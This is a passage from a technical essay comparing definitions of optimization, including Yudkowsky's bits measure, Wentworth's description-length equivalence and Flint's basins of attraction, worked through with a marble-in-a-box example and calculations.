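Adding this to the original six requirements makes the result even less interesting. Substituting c·(E_q[u] − E_p[u]) for each term shows that c must be the same for p₁ and p₂, and therefore for every baseline. Dividing by the gap between the best and worst outcomes still works. If one machine raises the marble's chance of being in the bottom row from ¼ to ½ and a second then raises it to 1, the scores are 0.25 and 0.5, which add up to 0.75, the score for the whole change. Dividing by the largest possible gain doesn't work, because the same two steps score 1/3 and 1 while the whole change scores 1.

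Garrabrant's measure fails the requirement too. In the reverse order, the two steps score 0.21 bits and 1 bit, but the whole change scores 2. Scores for independent tasks don't add up either. Suppose there are two boxes, with each marble in a bottom row worth 1, and a machine shakes only the first box. The machine scores 2 bits judged on that box alone, but just 0.90 bits judged on the total for both boxes, because the least disturbance that does as well raises each marble's chance of being in the bottom row instead of making one marble certain to be there.

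Altair's 2012 ratio does better here. Added up over time, it gives the logarithm of the ratio of final to initial expected utility, as long as both are positive. In base 2, going from ¼ to ½ and from ½ to 1 each count as 1 bit, so the total is 2 bits, which matches Yudkowsky's score for the shaken marble. But this works only because failure has a utility of exactly 0, and the same preferences could be represented with a different value.

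*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* considers adding up Yudkowsky's bits for the state at every moment. Optimization then becomes ordinary reward maximization, in which the best agent is the one that collects the largest total.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies when optimizing an imperfect proxy for human values ends in catastrophe. Its definition of an optimizer contains a quantity that does add up over steps. An optimizer here is a function that takes a power k, a value function and a baseline, and returns a new distribution. At k = 0 nothing changes. As k increases, the expected value never falls, and in the limit it approaches the highest value available and the probability concentrates on outcomes close to the best. One of the paper's examples, the Boltzmann optimizer, has the same exponential form as the least-disturbance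 solution.

For the marble, a Boltzmann optimizer with k = 1.10 raises the chance of the bottom row from ¼ to ½. Applying it twice raises the chance to ¾, the same as applying one with k = 2.20 once, so the powers of successive steps add. Certain success would take infinite power, as it does in the posted version of Garrabrant's measure. The number k also depends on the units of utility. If the bottom row is worth 2 instead of 1, the preferences are unchanged, but half the power achieves the same result.

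## A probability model that the world is made to fit (Wentworth)

A Boltzmann optimizer uses utilities to reweight a baseline distribution. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), Wentworth uses a similar exponential formula to replace the utility function with a probability distribution over outcomes, which becomes the optimization target X. Optimizing a system then means making its state shorter to describe, on average, in a code designed for that distribution.

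A good code gives common things short descriptions. Morse code, for example, uses a single dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". If outcomes follow a distribution m, the best code describes outcome x in log₂(1/m(x)) bits, so an outcome with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. (Lengths can be fractions because one can encode many outcomes together.)

Wentworth keeps a code fixed and lets the world change to match it, whereas people normally choose a code to match the world. Suppose a code for describing a building site is based on a model in which the site probably has a house on it. A site with a house then takes fewer bits to describe than one with piles of lumber, so building the house shortens the description. Leon Lang's review of the post compares this to machine learning in reverse, because an optimizer changes the world to fit the model instead of training the model to fit data.

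### From utilities to code lengths

If q is the distribution of what actually happens, the expected description length is

L(q) = Σ q(x) log₂(1/m(x))

Anyone who minimizes this is maximizing expected utility, with log₂ m(x) as the utility of x. Wentworth's main result is that one can also start from any utility function u over finitely many outcomes and find a matching m. In base 2, one makes each outcome's probability proportional to 2 to the power of its utility:

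m(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z = Σ 2^u(y)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The code length of x is then log₂ Z − u(x), and averaging over q gives

L(q) = log₂ Z − E_q[u]

Nothing the optimizer does can change Z, so each unit of expected utility gained saves exactly one bit.

For the marble, let the four lower slots have utility 1 and the other twelve have utility 0. Then Z = 4 × 2 + 12 × 1 = 20, so m gives each lower slot a probability of 1/10 and every other slot 1/20. The code lengths are 3.32 bits for a lower slot and 4.32 bits for any other. Encoding the slot takes 4.07 bits on average for the untouched marble and 3.32 bits for the shaken one. The saving of 0.75 bits equals the rise in expected utility from ¼ to 1.

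Wentworth defines an optimizer as something that takes a setting of whatever can be adjusted and returns a setting with a shorter expected description, unless the expected length is already minimal. It should do this from many initial settings. The definition doesn't require a separate part that does the optimizing, since the setting could be the state of a physical system that changes by itself. In a reply to a commenter, Wentworth adds that neither distribution, q or m, has to be the optimizer's own model of the world. An outside observer uses q to describe what happens, and m specifies what the world is being optimized toward.

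### Fewer states, and which ones

The expected length splits into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

L(q) = H(q) + KL(q‖m)

H(q) is the entropy of q, the average description length under the best code for q. It falls when the world is confined to fewer states, whichever states those are. The KL divergence is the average number of extra bits needed when using the best code for m instead. (Lang's review points out that the post prints the two distributions in the opposite order.) The table gives both parts, in bits, for utility gaps of 1 and 10 between the bottom row and the rest.

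| Where the marble ends up | Entropy | KL, gap 1 | Total, gap 1 | KL, gap 10 | Total, gap 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any slot (untouched) | 4 | 0.07 | 4.07 | 5.50 | 9.50 |
| Bottom row | 2 | 1.32 | 3.32 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Top row | 2 | 2.32 | 4.32 | 10.00 | 12.00 |
| Always slot 1 | 0 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Optimization is often described as pushing the world into a small set of states. Entropy measures how small that set is, but it is the same for the bottom and top rows, and only the KL term differs between them.

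Wentworth reads the KL term as an instruction to make the world look like the model m. But with a gap of 1, shaking the box makes the marble look less like the model, raising the divergence from 0.07 to 1.32 bits. The model gives the bottom row a 40% chance, which is closer to the untouched marble's 25% than to the shaken marble's 100%. The total falls only because entropy falls by more than the divergence rises. An anonymous commenter objected similarly that if an optimizer could impose any distribution, it would make the best outcome certain, so only entropy would matter. Wentworth answered that the KL term still determines which outcome is best.

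Wentworth's reading works better when the total entropy can't change, as in some problems in physics. Suppose the box's casing has four possible states. Its state is known before the shaking, and afterwards all four are equally likely, so the casing gains the 2 bits of entropy that the marble loses. Nobody cares which state the casing is in, so the extended model treats all four as equally likely, which adds 2 bits to every description. The total entropy is now 4 bits both before and after the shaking, while the divergence falls from 2.07 to 1.32 bits. The saving is still 0.75 bits, all from a better fit to the model. He argues that adding variables in this way can always keep the entropy fixed.

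Even so, we can't read every detail of the model m as part of the world an optimizer is trying to bring about. The preferences are the same whether the utility gap is 1 or 10, but the model's probability for the bottom row is 40% in the first case and 99.7% in the second. If we describe the box more finely, dividing each bottom slot in two, the 40% becomes 57%, although the preferences haven't changed.

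### Agents that do try to match a distribution

Active inference, a theory of behavior from neuroscience, also represents preferences by a probability distribution. Wentworth thought Karl Friston, the theory's best-known proponent, had probably said all this already. Friston's agents minimize a quantity with two terms. MacDermott confirmed in the comments that one of them is exactly Wentworth's expected description length. The other rewards gaining information. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) likewise says that removing the reward for information leaves the expected utility of economics.

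Active inference and Wentworth's theory treat entropy differently. In a formal comparison of the two, *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn, 2025) notes that when an agent can observe the state of the world directly, active inference minimizes KL(q‖m) alone. This equals Wentworth's expected length minus the entropy of q, so higher entropy lowers the quantity the agent minimizes. With a gap of 1, such an agent would leave the marble untouched, because the KL divergence is 0.07 if it does so and 1.32 if it shakes the box. An agent that minimizes description length would shake the box. With a gap of 10, both would shake it. *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) points out more generally that the two objectives become identical when the desired distribution is very sharply peaked.

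"A model that the world is made to fit" therefore describes the active inference agent more literally than it describes an ordinary utility maximizer. But a maximizer that always prefers more success is closer to what people mean when they say a key is optimized for its lock. They don't mean that the key should open the lock 40% of the time.

### Why the saving isn't a measure of optimization

With a utility of 10 for the lower slots, the expected description length falls from 9.50 bits to 2.00, a saving of 7.5 bits instead of 0.75. The marble did the same thing in both cases, and the two utility functions represent the same preferences. Changing the gap between the two utilities can make the saving any positive number. A gap of 8/3 gives Yudkowsky's 2 bits, but the only reason to choose it is to get that answer.

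*Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes this its main criticism of the proposal. Since L(q) = log₂ Z − E_q[u], switching from utility to description length only adds a constant to the utility function and reverses the sign, because shorter is better. The equivalence is therefore as strong as it could be, but the extra "bits" are just units of utility. The saving therefore fails the requirement that rescaling a utility function should leave the score unchanged. Wentworth had already noted that his construction gives a family of models for each utility function, one for every positive scale.

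Wentworth nevertheless defended bits as an absolute scale to a commenter, localdeity, who imagined a world with 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and someone who dislikes a randomly chosen quarter of them. Satisfying this person shortens the description of the world only from 100 bits to 99.58, however strongly they feel. Wentworth replied that the reduction should be small because the target is large, easy to hit and leaves plenty of room for what other agents want. He added that compression provides a meaningful measure of how big a change is, which utility alone can't do.

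But the 0.42 bits comes from counting states, as Yudkowsky does. If all the states are equally likely at first, Wentworth's own formula gives a saving of 0.25 bits when the utility gap is 1 and 2.5 bits when it is 10. I think his defense is a good argument for Yudkowsky's measure rather than his own.

Localdeity also pointed out that the number of states a goal rules out can be a poor guide to how much work it takes. Putting ten heavy rocks in the top row of a set of shelves takes more work than putting them in the bottom row, though both goals are equally narrow. Wentworth suggested that the work matters because the same energy could have shortened descriptions elsewhere in the world. Localdeity replied that a given amount of energy could turn either one huge stone die or 1,000 small dice to chosen faces. Turning the huge die rules out about 2.6 bits' worth of possibilities, while turning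 the small dice rules out about 2,585.

### Where a scale might come from

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun had connected utility and information by a similar formula twelve years before Wentworth. In *A conversion between utility and information* (Ortega and Braun, 2009), they look for a way to assign a reward to every event in a random process. Rewards must add up, so that the reward for coffee and a croissant is the reward for the coffee plus the reward for the croissant given the coffee. More probable events must also have higher rewards. Only one kind of function meets these conditions:

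r(x) = k log P(x), with k > 0

They also show how to rescale and shift given desirabilities to get such rewards, which then define a probability distribution. Wentworth's construction does the same with utilities. Ortega and Braun later describe the constant as a conversion factor between utility and information. It is the same freely chosen scale that determines whether the marble's saving is 0.75 or 7.5 bits.

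A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested that real systems might determine this factor. A perfect maximizer behaves the same whether the stakes are 1 or 10, but many real systems may just choose better options more often, with probabilities that depend exponentially on utility. Suppose a machine gets the marble into the bottom row 90% of the time and otherwise leaves it in a random higher slot. Each bottom-row slot is then 27 times as likely as each higher one, which corresponds to a utility gap of log₂ 27 = 4.75 bits.

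In the discussion, the co-author asked where such a scale would come from, and the example shows why that is a problem. A more reliable machine would appear to want the bottom row more. The 4.75 bits combine how much the machine "cares" with how well it works, and we can't separate the two by observing the marble.

### Goals with no best outcome

Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the equivalence could apply to an agent that always wants more paperclips, since no description can be shorter than 0 bits. Shah answered that a world with room for more paperclips also takes more bits to describe before anyone optimizes it. Suppose a world can hold at most N paperclips, each worth 1 unit of utility. Then Z = 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᴺ = 2ᴺ⁺¹ − 1, so a world full of paperclips takes about 1 bit to describe and an empty one takes about N + 1.

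If N has no limit, Z is infinite and every number of paperclips takes infinitely many bits. Wentworth proposes leaving out Z and tracking only differences in bits, so that each extra paperclip still saves one bit. Statisticians use such "improper" distributions, which don't sum to 1. But the unnormalized 2^u(x) is only the utility function in another notation. The target is a probability distribution when Z is finite, as it always is with finitely many outcomes and finite utilities.

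A limit on utility isn't enough to make Z finite. If every whole number of paperclips has a utility of 1, Z is still infinite. Ortega and Braun state their version for any countable set of outcomes whose desirabilities have an upper bound, but it doesn't hold in this example.

### Finding a target that nobody has announced

A river bed has no given utility function, so anyone asking what it is optimized for has to get m from another source. Ortega and Braun suggest that an observer can attribute purposes to a system without an explicit reward, because its behavior shows which histories it tends to produce. If more probable histories are more desirable to the system, its own distribution is its target. For the shaken marble, this gives −2 bits to each lower slot and minus infinity to the rest, which is a reasonable description of "low".

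However, the same method gives a target to anything that behaves in a regular way, including the sand pile. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) describes a related assumption in active inference, that agents prefer likely events, as odd at first sight, since likely events can be bad. For example, someone born into poverty will probably lack basic goods, but this doesn't mean they prefer to lack them.

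Wentworth avoids the problem by keeping m separate from what actually happens, but his definition then doesn't determine which m to use. Shaking the box shortens the description under a model that favors the bottom row, but also under one that favors slot 3 (by 0.19 bits, with a gap of 1) and one that disfavors only the top row (by 0.25 bits). Whenever a distribution changes, some model gives the new one a shorter expected description than the old. Requiring the improvement to occur from many starting points rules out some accidents, but it doesn't rule out a sand pile, which settles at its usual slope from many starting points.

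Description length may still help here if one also counts the bits needed to specify m, much as Yudkowsky's rule counts the bits needed to describe a target against it. Wentworth's equivalence leaves these bits out. He uses the code to express what is wanted, and including them would mean using the code to explain what happened instead.

One also has to choose which variables to describe. A commenter imagined a programmer who speeds up a slow algorithm on a server, which then uses the spare capacity for various other useful tasks. The contents of the server's memory might become harder to describe, although the programmer has clearly optimized something. Wentworth replied that one should compress the program's running time, not the state of the whole machine. That is sensible if one already knows that the programmer wanted speed, but an observer who saw only the machine's memory would first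 have to work out that running time was the relevant variable.

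## A set of states reached despite disturbance (Flint)

Wentworth requires an optimizer to improve things from many starting points, but only as a side condition. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), the alignment researcher Alex Flint makes this requirement central. He defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move from any state in a large set into a much smaller set, even when something disturbs it on the way.

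The optimization target X is the smaller set, called the target set, so its signature is state → "in" or "out". The larger set is the basin of attraction, and the definition also needs a class of disturbances from which the system recovers. Flint states it in words. If P is the target set, B the basin and D a class of disturbances that each change the system's state, it amounts to three conditions:

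1. Left alone, the system gets from every state in B to a state in P.
2. A disturbance in D never takes the system out of B.
3. P is small compared with B.

Flint's definition doesn't rank the states or use a baseline distribution. It depends on whether the system would return to a result after a disturbance, however improbable that result was. The definition also applies to the whole system, including whatever does the optimizing, so it doesn't require working out what the world would be like without the optimizer.

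The marble box meets Flint's definition only while the shaking continues, whereas Yudkowsky's measure gives 2 bits either way. Suppose the marble has reached slot 2 and someone moves it to slot 14. If the box is still tipped and shaking, the marble returns to the bottom row, so the target set is slots 1 to 4 and the basin is all 16 slots. If the shaking is over and the box lies flat, the marble stays in slot 14.

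A finished key is like the box at rest. If someone files down one of its ridges, the ridge doesn't grow back, so the key isn't an optimizing system. The locksmith, the tools and the blank together are an optimizing system, and the finished key is part of a state in their target set. Flint's definition therefore applies to processes, and it can explain why people call an object optimized only by referring to the process that made the object.

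It does help with the box whose bottom row is red. Suppose a state includes the slots' colors as well as the marble's position, and repainting counts as a disturbance. If someone paints the top row red and the bottom row gray, the marble still goes to the bottom. The system recovers "low" after this disturbance but not "red", so the two targets no longer get equal credit.

### A program and a building site

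Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It looks for the x that minimizes (x² − 2)², starting from x = 1 and moving a little way down the slope at each step:

x ← x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

The first step takes x from 1 to 1.004, and near √2 each step removes about 1.6% of the remaining error. If someone overwrites x with 3 mid-run, the next step gives 2.916, and later steps bring x down to √2. Few programs recover from changes like this. Overwriting a variable in a web server while it handles a request will probably crash it or produce a wrong answer.

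The basin is smaller than the full set of numbers the computer can represent, which is what Flint takes it to be. Overwriting x with −1 sends the program to −√2, which minimizes the function equally well. At 0 the slope is zero, so the program stops. From 23, each step overshoots by more than the last, and x grows without limit. Values between 0 and 15.8 lead back to √2, apart from some extremely close to 0. This mistake about one example doesn't affect the definition, since Flint says that every basin has an edge and that a system which crosses it "dies".

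The second example is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, beds, power, materials, a blueprint and a reason to do the work. Left alone, they build a house that matches the blueprint. If someone sneaks in at night, knocks down a wall and moves the lumber, the builders repair the damage the next day. The basin is every arrangement with living builders and usable materials, and the target set is the much smaller set of arrangements that contain the right house. Scrambling the atoms would take the chamber out of the basin, because no builders would be left.

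Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, because although they always come to rest, moving one changes where they all stop. Flint also rules out a satellite, because a nudge puts it in a new orbit with no tendency to return to the old one. The essay later contradicts this by giving a satellite as an example of a system that settles into a repeating cycle of target states. The earlier classification is right, because without friction, nearby orbits don't converge to the original one.

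### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Robustness is one of three scales on which Flint compares optimizing systems. It measures how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. A ball in a valley will still roll to the bottom after someone moves or pushes it, but not after someone reshapes it into a cube. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier in its path. Flint concludes that optimization is a matter of degree, and that the ball alone is a weak case.

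The robot also adds ways to fail, since flipping one bit in its code could disable it. This is typical of systems that are high in duality, the extent to which the part that optimizes can be separated from the part it acts on. The robot is clearly the optimizer and the ball is what it optimizes. A tree grows to its full size even after losing branches, and may sprout a new trunk if cut down, but no part of it does the optimizing. Even its DNA doesn't qualify, because DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell, and damaging the DNA in a few cells hardly affects the tree.

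But a fragile optimizer isn't a reliable sign of duality. A commenter pointed out that one could still tell a well-built AI apart from what it was acting on, even though it would keep working after one of its servers failed.

Retargetability is how easily a tiny change to a system can give it a different target set while leaving it equally robust. Changing a sign in the robot's code might make it carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. No microscopic change to a valley would make a ball roll to the highest point. The tree is in between, because growing leaves of another shape would require the same genetic edit in all its cells. Wentworth's plan to retarget an AI's search depends on AI systems being more like the robot than the tree.

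### The bottle cap

Daniel Filan used a bottle cap to criticize definitions under which a system optimizes for something if there is more of it than there would be with the system missing or scrambled. Without the cap, much of the water in a bottle would end up elsewhere. The cap would therefore count as optimizing for water in the bottle, although it is only a rigid object that somebody designed to keep the water in.

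Flint answers that the target set here is no smaller than the basin. The system stays among the states with all the water inside, but it doesn't move into them from anywhere else. If a water molecule gets out, nothing brings it back.

This answer may exclude too much. One commenter imagined a highly capable AI that guards a chess position for as long as it can but stops caring about it once anyone moves a piece. If we describe only the pieces, the AI's target set and basin are the same, as with the cap, yet it is surely optimizing. If we describe more of the system, we can see the AI move the world from a state with a burglar at the door to one with the burglar gone, with the position intact in both. But a cap also turns "intact with a splash on the way" into "intact", so the difference is one of degree, in that the AI can handle many more kinds of threat.

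Filan's other example was his liver. He would earn much less without it, but it isn't optimizing his bank balance. Flint accepts that a person trying to make money is part of an optimizing system, but denies that one can generally ask which organ does the optimizing, just as one can't ask whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Filan asked because he wanted to be able to examine a program and tell whether it would optimize before anyone ran it, and Flint's definition describes only how a system behaves.

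In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* (2024), Filan gives a case in which an optimizer makes its own goal less likely. He is playing Go and trying to win. He doesn't know that the champion Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if he plays badly or disappears. Removing Filan would improve his side's chances, but he isn't trying to lose. Filan thinks Flint's definition handles this case correctly, at least if his opponent is weaker than he is.

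It does so for the whole system of players and board, which tends toward a win for Filan's side. It doesn't imply that Filan himself is the optimizer. Rohin Shah had suggested a test for crediting a part, under which an object solves a task if adding it to an environment creates an optimizing system for that task. But with Shin in the room, the environment already tends toward a win before Filan sits down, so by this test he contributes nothing. Crediting one part again requires comparing what happens with and without it.

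### Goals without an end and answers in one step

Some goals have no final state. A commenter gave the example of someone who always wants to travel faster. Flint notices the same problem with making money, where there is no highest bank balance. Any threshold, such as a million dollars, would be arbitrary. Using every threshold gives a series of target sets, each inside the last, which is a preference ordering in another form. Several commenters therefore wanted to keep the disturbances in Flint's definition but replace the target set with a utility function.

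Some optimizers also don't recover from disturbances. To minimize (x − 3)², a program can set the derivative, 2x − 6, to zero and solve for x, which gives the exact answer without a series of improving guesses. If someone changes the 6 to an 8 before the last step, the program returns 4 and never corrects the error. The commenter who raised this example argued that a definition of optimization shouldn't need to involve time, because the usual notion of an optimization problem doesn't. That seems right for solving problems on paper, but most of the evidence for judgments about rivers, trees and trained systems is what happens over time.

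### What counts as small

Flint considers the universe at most an extremely weak optimizing system, with high entropy as its target set. Every closed system eventually runs down into a state of high entropy, with its matter and energy spread out evenly, so the basin includes everything. But almost all possible arrangements of the universe's particles already have high entropy, so the target set is nearly as large as the basin. Trees and builders will also decay in the end, so to treat them as optimizing systems, one can assume an outside source of power or judge them only up to a chosen time.

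But the same reply would exclude the ball in the valley. In classical mechanics, a state gives the position and momentum of every particle. By Liouville's theorem, a region of states in a closed system may change shape over time but keeps its volume, so the states in a basin can never all end up in a target set of smaller volume. When a 100-gram ball drops one meter and comes to rest, it gives off about a joule of heat, which at room temperature adds more than 10²⁰ bits of entropy to the surroundings. When every particle is counted, vastly more states have the ball at the bottom and the ground slightly warmer than had the ball higher up.

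The ball qualifies only if we describe the system by the ball's position and ignore the heat. That choice is natural, and Yudkowsky's argument about the photon of waste heat suggests that some such choice is unavoidable. But the definition has to include the choice, because it changes which systems qualify. An animal's atoms can be arranged in countless ways that leave it dead, so death is a large target if we describe every atom. If we describe the animal only by its pulse and temperature, death is a single point, because a dead animal always ends up with no pulse and at room temperature.

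Extra variables can also inflate the comparison. In the shaking box, the basin is four times the size of the target set, which corresponds to 2 bits. If we attach ten switches that spring back to "off" whenever someone flips them, there are 2¹⁰ times as many starting states but no more target states. The figure rises to 12 bits, although the marble behaves as before.

Even when a state is a single number, the size of a set of states depends on how it is measured. The square-root program stops when the slope is almost flat, which happens near √2 but also within about a billionth of 0. By length, the program recovers from practically all of the interval between 0 and 15.8. But a standard 64-bit variable can hold far more numbers close to 0 than elsewhere, and the program recovers from only about 3% of the values such a variable can hold in this range. "Small" therefore has no definite meaning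 until someone chooses both the variables and a measure on them, which is much the same choice as Yudkowsky's baseline.

### Attractors and systems that wander

Mathematicians call a set of states that draws in its surroundings an attractor, and Flint acknowledges that his idea is very close to this one. A review posted with *The ground of optimization* argues that the clause about disturbances adds nothing, because a system that is still in its basin after a disturbance must return to the target anyway. This is true if a state describes everything that a disturbance could change. But if a state is only the ball's position, a barrier across the valley changes how the ball moves without changing its state, so the clause does add something.

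The reviewer's larger complaint is that the definition doesn't require learning, which lets an agent reach its goal in many different worlds without being told in advance which one it is in. Without that requirement, a study of dangerous optimization would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which call for quite different remedies.

Every attractor counts as an optimizing system on Flint's definition. This includes a metal bar that is hot at one end and evens out its temperature, and a river that cuts a new channel when rocks block the old one. It also includes a sand pile that slides back to its usual slope when someone makes it too steep, with "no steeper than the usual slope" as its target. Dovetail accepts this and says that agents are the more interesting kind of optimizer. *Robust Constraint*, an unfinished set of notes, rejects any notion of optimization that includes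 a ball rolling downhill, unless somebody shows that the notion is useful. Daniel C, in *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025), describes a narrower picture as typical, in which an agent causes its environment to have an attractor. That picture would exclude the sand pile, but applying it requires first knowing what an agent is.

Dovetail's position is consistent and suits a group that wants theorems about as many systems as possible, but it conflicts with the ordinary judgment that a sand pile isn't optimized. Recovery from disturbance may be part of why people call a process optimized, but it isn't sufficient.

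Other systems never settle. An ergodic system eventually visits every part of its state space, and in the long run the time it spends in each part is proportional to that part's size under a measure that the motion preserves. For a closed physical system, this measure is the volume in Liouville's theorem, so the system spends a thousandth of its time in a target set with a thousandth of the volume. Dovetail notes that optimization in such a system can only be temporary.

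A system with outside power can do better. Suppose each shake of the box puts the marble in a random bottom slot 99% of the time and in a random slot anywhere in the box, including the bottom row, the other 1%. The marble will eventually visit every slot, but it will spend 99.25% of its time in the bottom row. A definition that required the marble to stay there forever would exclude this system.

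### Patterns in the Game of Life

Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), tried to define Flint's terms exactly in a very simple world, Conway's Game of Life. It consists of an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. The rules don't separate an agent from its environment, so both are patterns of live cells.

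A pattern's context is its surroundings. A pattern is robust for a set of target boards P within a set of contexts C if placing it in every context in C produces a board in P, either immediately or at some later step. The context includes any disturbances from the start. For example, it may contain a glider, a five-cell pattern that travels diagonally, on course to hit the original pattern 50 steps later. The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts in which the pattern is robust for P.

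The study matches four patterns with Flint's examples. A block, a motionless square of four live cells, corresponds to the bottle cap, and a glider corresponds to the satellite. Neither counts as an optimizing system. An eater corresponds to the ball in the valley and does count, because it can absorb a glider that arrives on the right path and return to its original shape, with nothing else left on the board. A hypothetical eater that moves around looking for things to consume corresponds to the ball with the robot.

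Whether the block is an optimizing system depends on which disturbances are considered. If someone deletes any one of its four cells, the cell comes back at the next step, because it has exactly three live neighbors. The block would be an optimizing system if such deletions were the only disturbances. But Krakovna and Kumar consider what the surroundings might do to it, and by that standard it is fragile, because a single live cell placed against one of its sides wipes it out in four steps.

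The exact definitions also bring back trivial targets. Let P be the set of all boards that can be made by placing a given pattern in some context. The pattern is then robust for P in every context, because the board is in P from the start. P must be small to exclude such cases, but Krakovna and Kumar don't define size. They consider measuring it by the number of boards, the number of live cells, or the length of the shortest program that describes P, but find none of these clearly correct.

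At first they classed the empty board as an optimizing system too, because one or two stray live cells soon die and leave it empty again. They withdrew this when they realized that every finite pattern recovers from distant stray cells in the same way. A commenter thought they could keep the original classification by treating distant parts of the board as separate systems. The commenter gave the example of two distant planets that are about to collide, whatever people on Earth are doing, and accepted that the whole universe is then an optimizing system for the collision, but thought that one could analyze the planets and the people separately.

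The study counts a pattern as retargetable if a small change can make it robust for any of several targets. Rotating a glider gun, which fires a stream of gliders, can send them into any quarter of the board. Changing the input to a pattern that works as a computer can change its output. This suggests a conflict between two of Flint's scales, retargetability and robustness. If a small change can give a pattern a new target, a passing glider might make that change, and the pattern would then fail to reach its original target. Krakovna and Kumar leave open how general the conflict is. An engineer could presumably reduce it by shielding the input, much as a locked cover protects a thermostat's dial.

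### Putting a number on resistance

One attempt to measure resistance to disturbance compares three runs of the same system. It represents the system as a causal network, which records which variables depend directly on which others. Suppose we want to know how strongly a thermostat controls a room. In the first run, nothing disturbs the room. In the second, the room starts slightly warmer and the thermostat responds as usual. In the third, the room starts warmer by the same amount, but the thermostat repeats exactly what it did in the first run. If w, x and y are the room's temperatures at some later time in the three runs, the score in bits is

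Op = −log₂ |(x − w) / (y − w)|

A positive score means that the thermostat's response has shrunk the disturbance. In the proposal's first example, a thermostat set to 25°C measures how far the room is from 25°C at each step and removes 1% of that gap one step later. If the disturbance warms the room by one degree, the third run stays one degree warmer than the first forever. In the second run, the difference from the first falls to 0.37 degrees after 100 steps, which gives a score of 1.45 bits. A thermostat that removes 2% of the gap at a time scores 2.95 bits.

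Feedback never holds the room at exactly 25°C, and it doesn't need to. In *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, Weinberger (2025) argues that biologists and engineers often misdescribe control as keeping a variable constant, which typical feedback mechanisms don't do. This fits Flint's choice of a set of states as the target, since a set can be a range of temperatures.

The score also distinguishes feedback from confinement. An ideally rigid bottle cap behaves the same way in every run, so x equals y and the cap scores 0. The valley under the rolling ball scores 0 for the same reason, although Flint counts the ball and valley together as an optimizing system.

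A thermostat with limited power can score 0 even while it is warming a room toward its target. Suppose a thermostat can change the room by at most one degree per unit of time, and runs at full power until the room is within a degree of 25°C. In a cold room, a slight disturbance does not change what it does, so it scores 0 there. The proposal corrects for this by adding up the share of each small disturbance that the thermostat removes, over all starting temperatures from 5 to 45°C. After 10 units of time the total is 19.96 degrees, almost exactly the width of the range from which the thermostat has time to reach its target (15 to 35°C). Halving its power halves the total.

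The results differ more sharply from Flint's in the Lorenz system, a set of three equations best known for producing chaos. At one non-chaotic setting, all three variables return to zero after any disturbance, so Flint would call the whole an optimizing system. But the first variable gets a negative score for its effect on the second. A disturbance to the second variable fades more slowly when the first responds to it, because the first feeds part of the disturbance back. So a system can settle as a whole even though one of its parts slows its recovery. At a chaotic setting, the scores fluctuate widely and are mostly negative.

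The eventual aim is to apply the measure to neural networks. Someone would first have to choose which variables to disturb, which to keep on their recorded trajectories, and which to observe. Each choice can change the score.

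## A variable far from the optimizer (optimization at a distance)

A thermostat's score depends on which variable someone watches. In *Optimization at a Distance* (2022), Wentworth suggests choosing one far from the optimizer. He represents the world as a causal network and draws a boundary around the part that might be an agent. Arrows leaving this part are its actions, and arrows entering it are its observations. Two parts of the network are far apart if influence must pass through many layers of variables between them. For example, someone planning a party today influences an event next week, and the layers could be the states of the world on each day in between.

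On this view, the optimization target X needs two parts. The first is a variable, which maps a whole history of the world to a value, such as the slot the marble is in at noon tomorrow. The second specifies which values are wanted, and could be a set, a ranking, a utility function or a distribution. "Low" supplies only the second part, since it doesn't specify which marble or when.

### Rocks, bacteria and rolling balls

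Wentworth requires distance mainly to deal with a version of the trivial-target objection. One can draw a boundary around a rock, call everything that crosses it an action, and declare that the rock is optimizing for doing exactly what it does. Requiring the target to be far from the rock rules this out. A commenter pointed out that if you put a person in a messy room, you will sometimes find the room clean later, but a rock in the corner makes almost no difference to the room. Wentworth agreed that this was the idea, and said that a rock can at most be interpreted as optimizing itself.

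A ball rolling downhill is a less clear case. It seems to fail in the same way, because it moves only itself, but distance in time also counts. When another commenter pointed out that bacteria follow chemicals right next to them, Wentworth replied that a bacterium is optimizing its own future state, which is far from its present movements. By that reasoning, the ball's resting place is also far from its present position.

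One difference between the ball and the bacterium is whether the present state affects the target. In a valley with a single lowest point, the ball ends up there wherever it is now, whereas a bacterium that swam differently would end up somewhere else. But on a hillside with several hollows, the ball's present position determines where it stops, so distance alone can't exclude the ball. Wentworth presents distance only as a necessary condition. He names robustness to changes in the environment as another but leaves it for later.

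In a May 2026 revision of a reference page on optimization, Yudkowsky separates the two cases by how one predicts them. To predict a ball on a mountain full of pits, it helps to follow the slope under the ball until it gets stuck. Assuming that the ball steers around pits to reach the bottom quickly would give poor predictions. The moves of the chess program Stockfish, however, make sense mainly through the win they later lead to. Whether a distant result is needed to explain the present move seems closer to the ordinary distinction than distance itself.

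Wentworth also considers an objection from dynamic programming, a method for working backward from a later goal to the best action now. Given a utility function u over a distant variable Y, one can always define a utility function over the actions A themselves:

u′(a) = E[u(Y) | do(a)]

Here do(a) means that action a is taken, whatever would have happened otherwise. Suppose the target is for the marble to be in the bottom row when someone checks, but there is a 50% chance that something knocks it into a random slot before then. Leaving it in the bottom row is then worth ½ + ½ × ¼ = 5/8, and leaving it anywhere else is worth 1/8. The same kind of calculation converts any distant goal into an equivalent nearby one.

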